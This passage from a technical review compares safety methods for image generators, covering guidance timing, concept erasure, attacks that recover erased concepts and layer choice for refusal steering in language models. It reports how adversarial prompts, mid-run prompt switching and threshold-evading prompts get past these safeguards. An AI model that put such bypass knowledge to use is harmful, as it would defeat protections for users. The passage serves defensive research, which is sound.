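w(u) = exp(∫ᵤ^s_c L ds)

The weight w is largest at the start. If L is 2 and the deadline is 0.4, a push at the first moment counts e^0.8, or about 2.2, times as much as the same push at the deadline. In *Safety-Guided Flow (SGF)*, a poster on the same work, Kim, Kim and Park write, "Earlier guidance is provably better." They call the period before the deadline a critical window, but they choose the deadline, whereas the work in the previous section measured when content becomes fixed. Switching the push off after the deadline also requires assuming that the model alone will not make a safe sample unsafe again.

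The proof has a gap, however. Its reasoning holds on the unsafe side, where the model's motion can at worst magnify an existing problem and an early push leaves less to magnify. But on the safe side, the same assumption allows the model to pull a sample back towards the boundary. Suppose a sample starts at h = m/2 with no push, and the model lowers h as fast as the assumption permits. Once L·s_c exceeds 0.69, the inequality holds and the theorem implies that the sample has reached the margin, although h has been falling the whole time. Later pushes matter more in the worst case on the safe side, so the theorem does not prove that earlier pushes are better in general.

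The assumption behind switching off safety guidance is also doubtful under attack, because an adversarial prompt keeps steering the image at every remaining step. Kim and colleagues note that their hardest prompt set tests cases where the model's own updates to the image can outweigh the guidance.

Their timing experiments are better evidence than the theorem. They combined SGF with SAFREE, a safeguard that filters out the parts of a prompt's embedding closest to unsafe concepts, and tested it on three sets of adversarial nudity prompts. They varied the timing in three ways:

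- They lengthened the window from the first 20% of the run to the first 95%, with λ fixed at 0.03.
- They lengthened it in the same way but kept the total push constant, so that λ fell to 0.01 for a window covering the first 60%.
- They kept λ at 0.03 and moved a window of about 20% from the start of the run towards the end.

In all three tests, attack success was lowest when safety guidance was applied only during the first 20% or 40% of the run. Kim and colleagues show the rates only in bar charts, without exact values. The moving-window comparison isolates the effect of timing best because it changes little else, and guidance worked best there when applied at the start.

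In the first test, the longer windows let more nudity through than the shorter ones, even though they included the same early guidance. The theorem does not explain this, because in its formula extra guidance never makes the result worse. The guidance may have been too strong, since λ = 0.03 is 20 times the 0.0015 that the team used in its main nudity experiment. The team did not repeat the timing tests at the lower strength.

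Stopping guidance early clearly improved image quality. In one experiment, the team used SGF on a model that had memorised its training images. Full guidance reduced copying slightly more, lowering the 95th percentile of similarity to those images from 0.437 to 0.317, compared with 0.328 for the early stop. But the early stop produced much better images, with an FID of 32.44 rather than 43.07 (lower is better). In a separate test of image variety on Stable Diffusion 3, stopping after the first 22% of the time scale lowered FID from 36.81 to 31.81.

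### Results on adversarial nudity prompts

*Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) compares SGF with a newer method, DSC, by adding each to SLD and to SAFREE on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The first three numeric columns give attack success rates on three prompt sets, and the FID and CLIP scores come from harmless captions.

| Safeguard | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion | FID | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
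| None | 0.797 | 0.809 | 0.962 | 25.04 | 31.38 |
| SLD | 0.481 | 0.629 | 0.881 | 36.47 | 29.28 |
| SLD + SGF | 0.228 | 0.353 | 0.297 | 36.83 | 28.13 |
| SLD + DSC | 0.089 | 0.060 | 0.169 | 32.68 | 28.65 |
| SAFREE | 0.278 | 0.353 | 0.601 | 25.29 | 30.98 |
| SAFREE + SGF | 0.051 | 0.164 | 0.423 | 23.73 | 30.36 |
| SAFREE + DSC | 0.025 | 0.137 | 0.167 | 20.95 | 30.36 |

Ring-A-Bell has only 79 prompts here, so the SLD rates correspond to 63 unsafe images with no safeguard, 38 with SLD alone, 18 with SLD and SGF, and 7 with SLD and DSC. With SAFREE, adding SGF left four unsafe images and adding DSC left two. MMA-Diffusion gives a firmer comparison because it has 1,000 prompts. DSC's advantage over SGF on that benchmark was 13 percentage points with SLD and 26 with SAFREE, and both 95% confidence intervals excluded zero.

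The classifier, NudeNet, probably makes SGF look safer than it is. When five PhD students labelled the MMA-Diffusion images without knowing which method had produced them, they judged 44% of the SLD + SGF images unsafe, while NudeNet flagged 30%. For SLD + DSC, the students judged 15% unsafe and NudeNet flagged 17%. Kim and colleagues had used NudeNet scores to select SGF's 515 unsafe examples, so the method may be better at avoiding what NudeNet detects than what people consider unsafe.

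SAFREE + DSC has a better FID score than the model with no safeguard, but this is weak evidence that it improves pictures because the score can change with the number of images. The paper used 10,000 images for these scores, and with 30,000 the score for SLD + DSC fell from 32.68 to 26.54. CLIP scores fell with every safeguard, so the images matched harmless prompts somewhat less well.

The rows for existing methods match those in Kim and colleagues' paper to the last digit, perhaps because of shared code and random seeds, so the two papers are not independent measurements. SLD did much worse in the 2025 embedding study, which reported a rate of 0.968 on its own set of Ring-A-Bell nudity prompts, with different settings and scoring rules. All of these prompts were fixed in advance, so none had been adapted to SGF or DSC.

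Every row pairs SGF with either SLD or SAFREE. SGF acted during the first 40% of the run, while the other safeguard followed its own schedule. The results show that early guidance from SGF adds protection, but not whether it would be enough alone.

### Schedules that respond to the image

At each step, DSC evaluates a full correction and a milder one that preserves more of the prompt's harmless content. It uses cosine similarity to estimate how well each correction targets the unsafe content and how much it would interfere with the rest. Of the corrections that meet set thresholds, it applies the one that best targets the unsafe content. If neither meets them, SLD or SAFREE acts alone.

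From 72% of the run onwards, DSC gradually reduces its correction, by up to 85%. It can act at full strength long after SGF has stopped, and it had lower attack success rates than SGF on every prompt set and better FID. This counts against the idea that guidance must end early to be safe or to preserve quality, although the two methods also differ in the direction and strength of their corrections. When DSC's developers replaced the component that controls strength and release with SAFREE's default, attack success on MMA-Diffusion rose from 0.167 to 0.492, the largest increase among five replacements they tested. Because that component controls both strength and timing, the test does not separate their effects.

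Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal Guidance*, let the strength follow an estimate of how much of the unwanted concept is present. The estimate is based on

‖ε(z, c) − ε(z)‖² − ‖ε(z, c) − ε(z, u)‖²

which is positive when the prediction for the user's prompt is closer to the unsafe prediction than to the blank one. The method combines evidence from earlier steps with a forecast of the finished image. Below a threshold it does nothing, and above it the push grows in proportion to the excess. An earlier method, Dynamic Negative Guidance, instead multiplies the push by the odds p/(1 − p), where p is the estimated probability that the concept is present. Those odds jump from 9 to 99 as p goes from 0.9 to 0.99, so a small error in p can cause a huge change in strength.

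*SafeGuide* builds on the observation that unsafe content emerges at different phases for different prompts, much as the prompt-switching experiments found for ordinary concepts. It uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to choose the timing and strength of a bell-shaped guidance schedule, whose peak can come earlier or later depending on the prompt.

Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small network to set the strength of text-based guidance every five steps in a 50-step run. A second network estimates how unsafe the developing image is. Training rewards reductions in that estimate and penalises unnecessary changes. Reductions at later steps count for more because the estimate better predicts the final image by then. On adversarial prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the method cut the share of inappropriate images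 from 49% to 17%, compared with 20% for both SAFREE and SLD at its maximum setting. On ordinary unsafe prompts, it only tied with SAFREE at 21%, although another table in the paper gives 19%.

In the more revealing test, Han and Lee began with a harmless prompt. Partway through generation, they switched to a sexual prompt and added a small disturbance to the noisy image, optimised to make the result less safe. The table gives the share of unsafe images by the point at which the attack began.

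| Safeguard | No attack | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 60% | 72% | 65% |
| Learned policy | 19% | 28% | 33% | 48% |
| SAFREE | 21% | 62% | 68% | 63% |
| SLD, maximum | 22% | 51% | 58% | 61% |

Han and Lee did not test SGF, but its guidance ends at 40% of the run, so it cannot counter an attack that begins at 50%. Keeping guidance on throughout was not enough either, since SLD at its maximum setting guides every step and still failed more than half the time. The learned policy also weakened against the attack that started latest, when few steps remained. These attacks require access to the sampler, and someone with that access could often remove the safeguard instead. The threat is more realistic for services that accept partly noised images or let users change the prompt during a run.

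### How far the two sides disagree

Expressed as shares of the run, the recommended windows overlap considerably.

| Method | What it pushes away from | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| SLD, weak to strong | Text description | From 14–30% to the end |
| Delayed negative prompt | Text description | 17% to 50% |
| Learned embedding vector | Text description | From 30% to the end |
| SGF, for nudity | Example images | 0% to 40% |

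Delayed guidance still begins within the first third of the diffusion run, and early guidance can last until 40% of the way through. Both sides agree that starting after the halfway point is too late. They disagree about whether to apply guidance during roughly the first 15% to 30% of the run.

Early in sampling, text-based guidance depends on the network's prediction for the unsafe words, which may not yet correspond to anything in the image. Example-based guidance needs only the distance between the current estimate of the image and a set of stored pictures, which the sampler can calculate from the first step. That estimate is still blurry, so guidance at this stage probably affects broad composition and colour more than nudity itself. Example-based guidance may well work best from the first step, and text-based guidance most efficiently after a short delay.

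The two sides also measure success differently. Those who favor delay count keeping the original picture as part of success, whereas the SGF timing tests measured only how often nudity got through. Preserving the original composition matters much less than blocking the content when a prompt asks for nudity, but unnecessary changes are the main problem when the prompt is harmless.

None of these experiments shows that delaying a text-based push blocks more unsafe images. In Ban and colleagues' large comparison, negative prompting throughout removed more objects than the delayed window, but it also ran for longer. A developer who cares most about blocking therefore has reason to start text-based guidance at the first step and keep it on, even though this changes the picture more. Copying SGF's schedule for a negative prompt would be riskier, because pushing early and then stopping is the pattern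 that produced the unwanted glasses. The most useful missing experiment would repeat SGF's moving-window test with a text-based push, on both adversarial and harmless prompts.

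## Erasing concepts in later denoising steps, and few-step generators

Guidance offers little protection once a model's code is public, because a user can delete the lines that apply it. Concept erasure changes the model's weights instead. This is harder to undo, but it is also harder to limit to particular denoising steps, because a diffusion model uses the same weights at every step.

### Reversing the guidance partway through

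Li and colleagues based ANT, the retraining method in *Set You Straight*, on an experiment with guidance alone. They let the sampler follow the prompt until a chosen timestep t′, then made it move away from the prompt for the rest of the run:

before t′: ε̂ = ε(z) + s·δ

from t′ onwards: ε̂ = ε(z) − s·δ

Here δ = ε(z, c) − ε(z), the difference that the prompt makes.

Reversing at timestep 45 of their countdown from 50, or 10% of the way through, ruined the image's structure. Reversing at timestep 25, or 50%, was too late to change more than fine details. Reversing at timestep 35, or 30%, still produced natural-looking people but removed the attribute named in the prompt. A doctor became a model, a man became a woman, and old and young people both became middle-aged.

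Li and colleagues call the steps after t′ "mid-to-late", but 30% is early compared with other work. The first of the three stages that Tinaz and colleagues compared lasted until 40%, and the weak setting of Safe Latent Diffusion doesn't switch on until 30%. The result also fits the concept insertion curves, in which age and gender usually locked in the middle of the run. Li and colleagues support the comparison with example pictures rather than success rates, so it shows only roughly where the useful range lies.

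### Training the reversal into the weights

ANT trains the model to make this turn by itself whenever a prompt names the erased concept. The loss has four terms:

L = L_preserve + λ₁·L_erase + λ₂·L_blank-early + λ₃·L_blank-late

Each term is a squared error between one of the model's predictions and a fixed target. In the table, ε₀ is the original model's prediction and η sets the strength.

| Term | Steps | Prediction it trains | Target |
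|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve | Before t′ | With the concept prompt | ε₀(z) + ηδ |
| Erase | After t′ | With the concept prompt | ε₀(z) − ηδ |
| Blank, early | Before t′ | With a blank prompt | ε₀(z) |
| Blank, late | After t′ | With a blank prompt | ε₀(z) |

If the model matched all four targets exactly, ordinary guidance would produce ε₀(z) + sηδ before t′ and ε₀(z) − sηδ afterwards, which is the reversal described above with strength sη. The two blank-prompt terms are included because guidance uses the blank prediction for every prompt, so changing it can affect everything the model generates.

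Li and colleagues tested the parts of the loss by erasing 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion v1.4. They then used a face-recognition program to check how often the model could still draw those celebrities and 100 others it was meant to keep. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the share of erased faces the program failed to recognise and the share of other faces it recognised.

| Training | Erased celebrities recognised | Other celebrities recognised | Combined score |
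|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 96.5% | 93.9% | – |
| Erase at all steps | 1.9% | 77.9% | 0.868 |
| Erase at all steps, hold blank predictions | 0.4% | 78.5% | 0.878 |
| Erase at late steps only | 3.1% | 80.9% | 0.882 |
| Erase late, hold late blank predictions | 0.8% | 80.1% | 0.887 |
| Erase late, preserve early steps | 9.1% | 85.5% | 0.881 |
| All four terms | 4.3% | 88.1% | 0.917 |

Restricting the erasing term to late steps improved results for the other celebrities by only three percentage points. Li and colleagues found that the model's predictions at early steps still changed, and they suspect this is because all steps share the same weights. A sampler can apply guidance at step 20 without changing step 5, but a weight update aimed at step 20 also alters what the model does at step 5. The training therefore has to protect the early steps explicitly, which the preserve term does.

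That protection makes erasure less complete. Adding the preserve term to late erasure raised recognition of the erased celebrities from 3.1% to 9.1%. The version that removed them most thoroughly acted at all denoising steps. Ban and colleagues found the same trade-off with delayed negative prompts.

The fairest comparison is with MACE, which trains a small add-on for each concept and merges the add-ons into the model. For the celebrity test, Li and colleagues kept this framework but replaced MACE's loss with their own. Both versions left 4.3% of erased celebrities recognisable, but ANT kept 88.1% of the others recognisable, compared with 84.6% for MACE. On 100 artistic styles, ANT removed the target styles more thoroughly than MACE but also damaged the styles it was meant to keep. Its CLIP score on ordinary captions was lower (27.6 versus 29.5, with 31.3 for the original model).

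ANT's most impressive result, on nudity, depended on the choice of weights as well as on timing. On the I2P prompts, NudeNet found 743 exposed body parts in the original model's images and 23 after ANT, while FID and CLIP scores on ordinary captions barely changed. The stronger version of ESD, an earlier method that trains the model to move away from a concept at every step, left 123. For this test, ANT updated only weights that had a large influence on nudity across many prompts and random seeds. When Li and colleagues updated the whole network instead, 295 exposed parts remained, more than twice as many as with ESD.

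### Recovering an erased concept

These scores come from prompts that name the concept or from real users' prompts, so they do not measure resistance to attack. By design, ANT leaves the first part of the path towards the concept and the model's behaviour on a blank prompt intact, and an attacker might be able to exploit both.

In *VisualErase*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran seven attacks on models from which various methods had erased Van Gogh's style. The methods included ESD and MACE, but not ANT. The table shows how often the style came back with direct prompts and under two of the attacks, UDA and TINA+. UDA searches for alternative prompts. TINA+ uses no text and instead relies on inversion, which works backwards from an image to a starting noise that reproduces it.

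| Model | Direct prompts | UDA | TINA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 76% | 96% | 76% |
| ESD | 2% | 32% | 60% |
| MACE | 4% | 56% | 72% |
| AdvUnlearn | 0% | 2% | 68% |
| STEREO | 0% | 0% | 46% |
| VisualErase | 0% | 0% | 0% |

AdvUnlearn and STEREO include adversarial prompts in their training. This stopped UDA but not TINA+, which showed that most of these models could still draw the concept. TINA+ is more a test of that ability than a practical threat, because someone who already has a picture gains little by getting it back.

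VisualErase trains on pairs of pictures. One contains the concept, and an edited copy keeps the same scene without it. For nudity, for example, the edit adds clothing. Training mixes noise into the first picture, x, as z = a·x + b·ε, and teaches the model to denoise the result into the edited copy, x′. The noise prediction that would do this is

(z − a·x′)/b = ε + (a/b)·(x − x′)

An unchanged model would predict roughly ε, so its squared error is about (a/b)² times the squared difference between the pictures. When the noise has three times the weight of the image, that error is a ninth of what it is when the weights are equal. VisualErase has no cut-off, unlike ANT, and trains on both noisy and clean stages, but its loss weights the later ones much more heavily.

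The bigger difference from ANT is that VisualErase redirects the model's predictions for the blank prompt, because an attack without text depends on them. ANT holds these predictions fixed to protect other concepts. To limit the damage, VisualErase also trains the model to treat the edited copies as it did before. Across all seven attacks, the highest success rate was 0% for Van Gogh's style, 8% for Taylor Swift's face and 0.1% for nudity. On ordinary captions, FID in the style test rose only from 14.0 to 14.7.

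This is strong evidence that erasure can preserve quality even when it affects the blank prompt. The evidence about security is narrower, because it covers only one artist, one celebrity and nudity, and uses attacks from earlier work. It also doesn't show how well ANT would resist the same attacks. MACE's 72% is a reason for concern because ANT borrows MACE's framework for erasing many concepts, but ANT uses a different loss, which could make it more or less vulnerable.

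### Diffusion transformers: which block, and when

Older versions of Stable Diffusion use a U-Net, a network that shrinks the image to a coarse grid and then expands it again. Newer generators such as FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 use transformers, which raises the question of which layers an intervention should act on, as well as which denoising steps.

In *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue against steering at one preselected layer. In their account, a text encoder represents harmful meaning before any image exists, the middle of the network ties that meaning to parts of the image, and the last blocks mix it with texture and rendering. Their system, SafeDIG, scores candidate positions before training and steers at the one predicted to be most stable. It uses a sparse autoencoder trained on the differences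 between activations for harmful prompts and for their safe rewrites.

Xue and colleagues compared autoencoders at three positions in FLUX.1 Dev. The model has 19 double-stream blocks, which process text and image separately but let them exchange information, followed by 38 single-stream blocks, which process them together. They trained each autoencoder on six categories of harm and adapted it to a seventh, sexual content. The table gives the share of images that detectors judged unsafe. For the last column, they instead adapted the autoencoders to MMA-Diffusion's adversarial prompts.

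| Where steering acts | Sexual | All seven categories | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 16.5% | 24.7% | 15.5% |
| Text encoder | 12.9% | 20.5% | 16.5% |
| Last double-stream block | 11.8% | 18.9% | 13.3% |
| Last single-stream block | 14.7% | 24.4% | 16.8% |

The double-stream block did best in every column and was the only position that helped against adversarial prompts. It was still the most reliable when the category changed from sexual content to violence. Xue and colleagues call it the middle of the network, but it is the 19th of 57 blocks. The "late" position is the last block, so no later block can act on the change. They did not compare any positions between these two.

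The same block performed best each time, so these results are evidence against choosing the layer badly rather than against using a fixed layer. The improvements are also modest. When Xue and colleagues generated ten images per prompt, the share of prompts with at least one unsafe image was 54.0% without steering and 54.3% with steering at the double-stream block, so steering there made almost no difference for a user willing to try ten times.

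The full SafeDIG system did better, with 11.5% of images unsafe and 38.0% of prompts producing at least one unsafe image. But a version with the routing component and no steering inside the model produced 16.9% unsafe images, which was also lower than any single position. The paper's appendix describes a rule that compares each prompt with a list of unsafe concepts, then allows, cleans or drops the prompt. Some of SafeDIG's advantage may therefore come from handling the prompt rather than from finding the right block.

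Xue and colleagues also state in the appendix that steering at "later diffusion timesteps" had stronger safety effects. This is weak support for intervening late in denoising. It comes from a case study that appears to use a single prompt, for a photograph of a zombie apocalypse. They add that images often became safer at later timesteps even without steering, which makes sense only if "later" refers to longer runs. The setting they rate as safest used 50 steps, while most of their images used 30. They list as a limitation that they did not narrow the effect down to particular timesteps.

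### Attention layers that settle open choices

The prompt "a photo of a doctor" doesn't specify the doctor's age, sex or race, so the model determines them. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) looks for the layers that determine such attributes. The team trained a simple classifier on the activations of each layer at each timestep and turned the best classifiers into steering vectors. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the chosen layers were self-attention layers, where parts of the image exchange information, and nearly all were at the narrowest point of the U-Net or soon after it.

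In a related test, the team retrained cross-attention layers to make the mix of people in portraits more even, and the choice of layer made a measurable difference. They measured imbalance as the distance between that mix and an even one.

| Retrained layers | Sex | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Random layers | 0.542 | 0.733 | 0.537 |
| Selected layers | 0.515 | 0.699 | 0.485 |

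Intervening in the selected layers brought two to three and a half times as much improvement as intervening in random ones, though most of the imbalance remained. The team chose these layers by changing the prompt in one layer at a time and checking whether the picture changed. This test measures a layer's influence directly, so it is a better guide to where to intervene than a classifier's accuracy.

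Steering had a much stronger effect. In FLUX, a vector applied to ten selected layers raised the share of women from 61% to 98%, and the opposite vector raised the share of men from 39% to 95%. The selected layers could come from both double-stream and single-stream blocks, so a useful intervention need not be limited to one block.

*Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* also delays steering until after the first 15 timesteps, which would be 30% of a typical 50-step run and matches ANT's turning point. It does so because example images kept their structure better with a later start and because the classifiers were less accurate early on. The second reason is specific to the method, since a steering vector taken from a poor classifier will probably be poor too. This reason does not show that the choice could not be influenced earlier. One vector derived from five timesteps worked about as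 well as separate vectors for every timestep, so a vector learned late might also work early.

None of this work tested harmful content. Influencing a choice that the prompt leaves open is probably easier than overriding one it makes explicitly.

### Generators with four or eight steps

Many newer generators need far fewer steps. Developers often make them by *distillation*, training a fast model to reproduce a slower one's output. A single step then covers an eighth or a quarter of the run, so a schedule such as "the first 20%" leaves almost no steps in which to intervene. In *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing*, Choi and Yoon (2026) found that Safety-Guided Flow (SGF) hardly changed a four-step model's output when applied only in its original window, so they extended it to the whole run for their comparisons.

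Their own method, VESFLOW, works on flow-matching models, which mix an image x₀ and noise x₁ in these proportions:

xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁

The model predicts the velocity v, which points from image to noise, and the sampler moves in the opposite direction from t = 1 to t = 0. At any time t, x̄ = xₜ − t·v is an estimate of the finished image.

Choi and Yoon asked how v would change if the model could produce only safe images. By Bayes' rule, the difference depends on how the chance of a safe result varies with xₜ. They approximate that chance as 1 − g(x̄), where g is a detector's estimate that the image is unsafe, and obtain

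Δv = [t/(1 − t)] · ∇g(x̄)/(1 − g(x̄))

VESFLOW adds λΔv to v. Since the sampler moves against v, this pushes the image toward lower g. The push grows when the detector rates the image as almost certainly unsafe and is close to zero when it rates the image as harmless.

The factor t/(1 − t) makes the push strongest at the start. It falls from 3 at t = 0.75 to 1 at t = 0.5 and one third at t = 0.25. It is infinite at t = 1, so Choi and Yoon cap it at about 17 or 50, depending on the setting. With four evenly spaced steps and the lower cap, the first step has about 80% of the total weight. The factor follows from the mathematics of the model's path, but the cap is a choice that largely determines what happens at the first step.

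They tested the effect of that step on the 79 Ring-A-Bell nudity prompts. The table gives the attack success rate.

| Setting | FLUX, 8 steps | MeanFlow, 4 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 64.6% | 70.9% |
| VESFLOW, first step skipped | 58.2% | 26.6% |
| VESFLOW, lower cap | 36.7% | 15.2% |
| VESFLOW, higher cap | 26.6% | 6.3% |

On FLUX, nearly all the benefit depended on the first step. On MeanFlow, a model that predicts the average velocity over each interval, the remaining three steps alone achieved most of the reduction. Skipping the first step also removes the strongest push, so the test does not separate the effect of timing from the effect of strength. Choi and Yoon would have to move a push of constant size from one step to another to separate them.

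The first step also did most of the damage to harmless images. With strong guidance on FLUX, FID was 61.5 when VESFLOW skipped that step and 67.5 when it used the higher cap, compared with 62.3 for no safeguard. Choi and Yoon avoid most of this damage by checking the prompt first and running VESFLOW only if the prompt resembles listed unsafe concepts. At their chosen threshold, the filter did not raise the Ring-A-Bell attack rate, but when the filter required the closest resemblance, the rate doubled to 54.4%. An attacker who knew about the filter would look for prompts that fall below the threshold.

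On the larger MMA-Diffusion set, VESFLOW cut attack success from 66.5% to 5.2% on FLUX and from 41.7% to 7.5% on MeanFlow. SGF reduced it only to 63.2% and 33.0%. One reason is that SGF adds fresh noise after each correction, and a short run has few steps left to remove it. VESFLOW was less successful against violence, where 42.8% of attacks still worked on FLUX. A competing method lowered that to 17.6% but discarded much of what the prompt asked for. As Choi and Yoon increased the number of steps, VESFLOW became less effective and SGF-style methods improved, though VESFLOW stayed ahead.

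### How long an early correction lasts

In *ReState*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) studied why short runs behave differently, using object removal from photographs as the test case. In SDXL-Turbo, a four-step model, the first step already produces a structured image in the area to be filled. In ordinary SDXL, which ran for 50 steps, the same area starts diffuse and takes shape gradually.

They found that later steps largely remove a small early correction in a long run but preserve it in a short one. At the first step, they moved the model's estimate of the image a tenth of the way towards the true background, then let the run finish undisturbed. The median final difference was 0.30 times the initial one in the 50-step run, but in the four-step run it grew to 1.38 times.

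This comparison changes both the model and the number of steps, so Lee and colleagues ran SDXL-Turbo with more steps and measured how much one correction at the first step reduced the trace of the object in the final picture. On a scale where 1 is complete removal, the effect was 0.0251 with four steps, 0.0122 with eight and 0.0059 with 16, so doubling the steps roughly halved it. Distillation matters too, since the effect was only 0.0088 when the original SDXL weights were run for four steps.

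A correction can last without being made at the best step. In another test, Lee and colleagues applied the full ReState correction at different steps while also blocking the model from drawing on the object elsewhere in its computation. Higher scores, in decibels, mean the result is more similar to a real photograph of the empty background.

| Steps corrected, out of four | Similarity to true background |
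|---|---|
| None | 15.50 |
| First | 16.85 |
| Second | 18.18 |
| Third | 18.47 |
| Second and third | 18.74 |
| First, second and third | 18.75 |
| All four | 17.26 |

The third of the four steps, which begins halfway through the run, was the best single step to correct. The model can redraw the area in any uncorrected step that follows a correction, and only one step follows the third. Correcting the last step made the result worse because the target is a blurry average of the surrounding background, and no step remains to add texture. ReState therefore weights its correction by λσ²/(1 + λσ²), where σ is the noise remaining after the step. Over the four steps, the weights are 0.99, 0.95, 0.79 and 0.

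Developers of safeguards for few-step models should therefore be cautious about relying on the first step alone. ReState also had an easier task than a safeguard would. It started with a known area to change and a known replacement, and it used an empty prompt. A harmful prompt would keep reintroducing the content at each remaining step, so a single early correction might fade faster under attack than it did here.

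## Which layer of a language model to steer

In a language model, as in a diffusion transformer, a developer can intervene at any layer. The usual safety intervention is to steer along the refusal direction so that the model declines harmful requests more reliably. The choice of layer can determine whether this works, does nothing or makes the model worse.

### Computing and adding a refusal direction

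The method goes back to Arditi and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, describe the usual recipe. A developer records the residual stream at a chosen layer on the last token of each prompt, then subtracts the average for answered prompts from the average for refused ones:

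r = mean(h over refused prompts) − mean(h over answered prompts)

Adding a multiple of r at that layer, h → h + λr, makes a refusal more likely.

Averaging removes most of what varies from prompt to prompt, such as the topic, and subtracting removes what the two sets share. This leaves whatever separates the sets, which may include things other than refusal. If the refused prompts were shorter, for example, r would partly encode length.

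Each combination of layer and token position gives a different direction r. Arditi and colleagues added theirs at one layer but at every token position, including those in the reply. Across chat models, the direction matters mainly in a band of middle layers.

### What layer sweeps have found

The simplest way to choose a layer is a sweep, in which the developer steers at each layer in turn and compares the results. *TOPOSTEER* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) did this with the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, steering towards personality traits rather than refusal. It asked the model yes-or-no questions about each trait and measured the probability the model gave to the answer matching that trait.

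For conscientiousness, steering at early layers left this probability close to its unsteered level of 82.1%. Steering at layer 15, just short of halfway, raised it, and steering at other layers lowered it. Steering at a layer picked at random from the middle third gave 81.9%, slightly worse than no steering. Steering at a layer picked by one version of the team's rule, described below, gave 87.1%.

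Guang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASRU*, compared three middle layers of Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model that handles images and text. They wanted the model to decline questions about people whose details it was supposed to forget, rather than to refuse dangerous requests. The refusal rate was 4.6% at layer 16, 8.0% at layer 17 and 7.8% at layer 18. These low rates were enough because a later round of reinforcement learning built on the few refusals that appeared.

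They chose layer 17, but its lead over layer 18 is too small to mean much. In a separate test, apparently with the same layer and strength, the rate was 5% instead of 8%. Increasing the strength λ from 1 to 3 in that test raised the rate from 1% to 5%, so strength mattered at least as much as the choice among these three layers.

Steering at a very early layer can break a model. In one experiment on a model trained to resist disturbances to its activations, steering at layer 2 or layer 3 made every reply invalid. The researchers had no clear explanation.

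### Why the ends of the network tend to fail

*Selective Steering* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) measured how harmful and harmless prompts separate at each layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by projecting each group's activations onto a single direction. In the early layers, both groups were near zero and overlapped. In the middle layers, harmful prompts clustered tightly on the positive side and harmless ones on the negative side. The separation persisted in the late layers but was weaker.

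This may explain why a vector computed at an early layer has so little effect. If the two groups hardly differ there, subtracting one average from the other leaves a short vector that mostly reflects chance differences in wording.

A developer could instead take a vector from a deeper layer and add it early. But Dang and Ngo found that activations grow rapidly through the early layers, so a vector that is modest relative to the activations in the middle of the network may be enormous relative to those at layer 2. Every later layer then processes input unlike any it received in training. This may be what went wrong in the experiment with invalid replies, but that is a guess.

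Activations grow sharply again near the output, so an added vector of fixed length has less effect, and few layers remain to turn it into a different reply. A change made after the last layer cannot alter the key and value vectors that the model stores for later tokens, so it can influence the rest of the reply only by changing which token comes next.

Steering at late layers sometimes works. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Nguyen and colleagues raised the probability of the conscientious answer from 69.4% to 84.9% by steering at layers 33 to 35, almost at the end of the network. Steering at layers 21 to 23 lowered it to 51.6%, which is close to chance. The test may favour late layers because it requires only a one-word answer, whereas a refusal has to hold for a whole reply. Still, ruling out late layers in advance would have excluded the best choice for this model and task.

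### Choosing layers without trying them all

Testing each layer of a 32-layer model on its own takes 32 tests, but testing every combination of three layers would take 4,960. Developers have therefore looked for rules that rank layers using only the activations they already collect to compute the steering vector.

Dang and Ngo's rule, Selective Steering, starts by finding one direction to use throughout the network. They compute a candidate at every layer and keep the one with the highest average cosine similarity to all the candidates. Calling this direction d, they steer only at layers where

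(mean harmful activation · d) × (mean harmless activation · d) < 0

To pass, a layer's two averages must fall on opposite sides of zero. A layer with average projections of 3 and −2 passes because their product is −6, while one with 8 and 2 fails because their product is 16, even though its groups are further apart. Even a layer that separates the groups perfectly would fail if all its activations shared a large offset along d.

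At the layers that pass, Dang and Ngo rotate the activation instead of adding a vector to it. A true rotation leaves the activation's length unchanged, which avoids pushes that are too large for one layer and too small for another. They show that an earlier method, Angular Steering, was meant to preserve the length but changed it in practice.

The researchers tested eight models with between one and nine billion parameters, rotating the activation through a full circle in 10-degree steps. They detected broken output using *perplexity*, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text and usually rises when the text becomes incoherent. Perplexity never exceeded their limit of 2.0 with Selective Steering, but often did with two versions of Angular Steering, especially in the smallest models. Accuracy on five short benchmarks stayed close to its original level.

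The rule takes little compute because it needs only one pass over 416 harmful and 416 harmless prompts. But the comparison changes both the layers and the type of rotation, so it does not show how much of the stability came from the choice of layers. Dang and Ngo also measured effectiveness by how far steering made models comply with harmful requests, so their results concern control in general rather than protection.

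### TopoSteer's persistence score

Nguyen and colleagues' rule uses the individual differences that go into a steering vector. For each question, they record the activation with the answer that matches the trait, x⁺, and with the answer that does not, x⁻. After rescaling the activations to make layers comparable, they compute

δᵢ = h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)

They then treat these differences as points in space and join them all with the shortest possible set of straight lines, called a minimum spanning tree. A layer's score is the total length of those lines, which in topology is called the total persistence of the points. The same score can be found by raising a distance threshold from zero, joining points into clusters when the distance between them is within the threshold, and adding up the thresholds at which clusters merge.

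Suppose three differences lie at 0, 1 and 3 on a line. The tree has length 1 + 2 = 3. Moving them to 10, 11 and 13 leaves the length at 3, but spreading them to 0, 2 and 6 doubles it. The score therefore measures how much the differences vary, not how large they are on average, even though steering uses the average.

An earlier rule, LayerNavigator, favours layers that separate the two groups well and whose differences point in similar directions. Its measure of separation is

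D = B/(B + σ²W)

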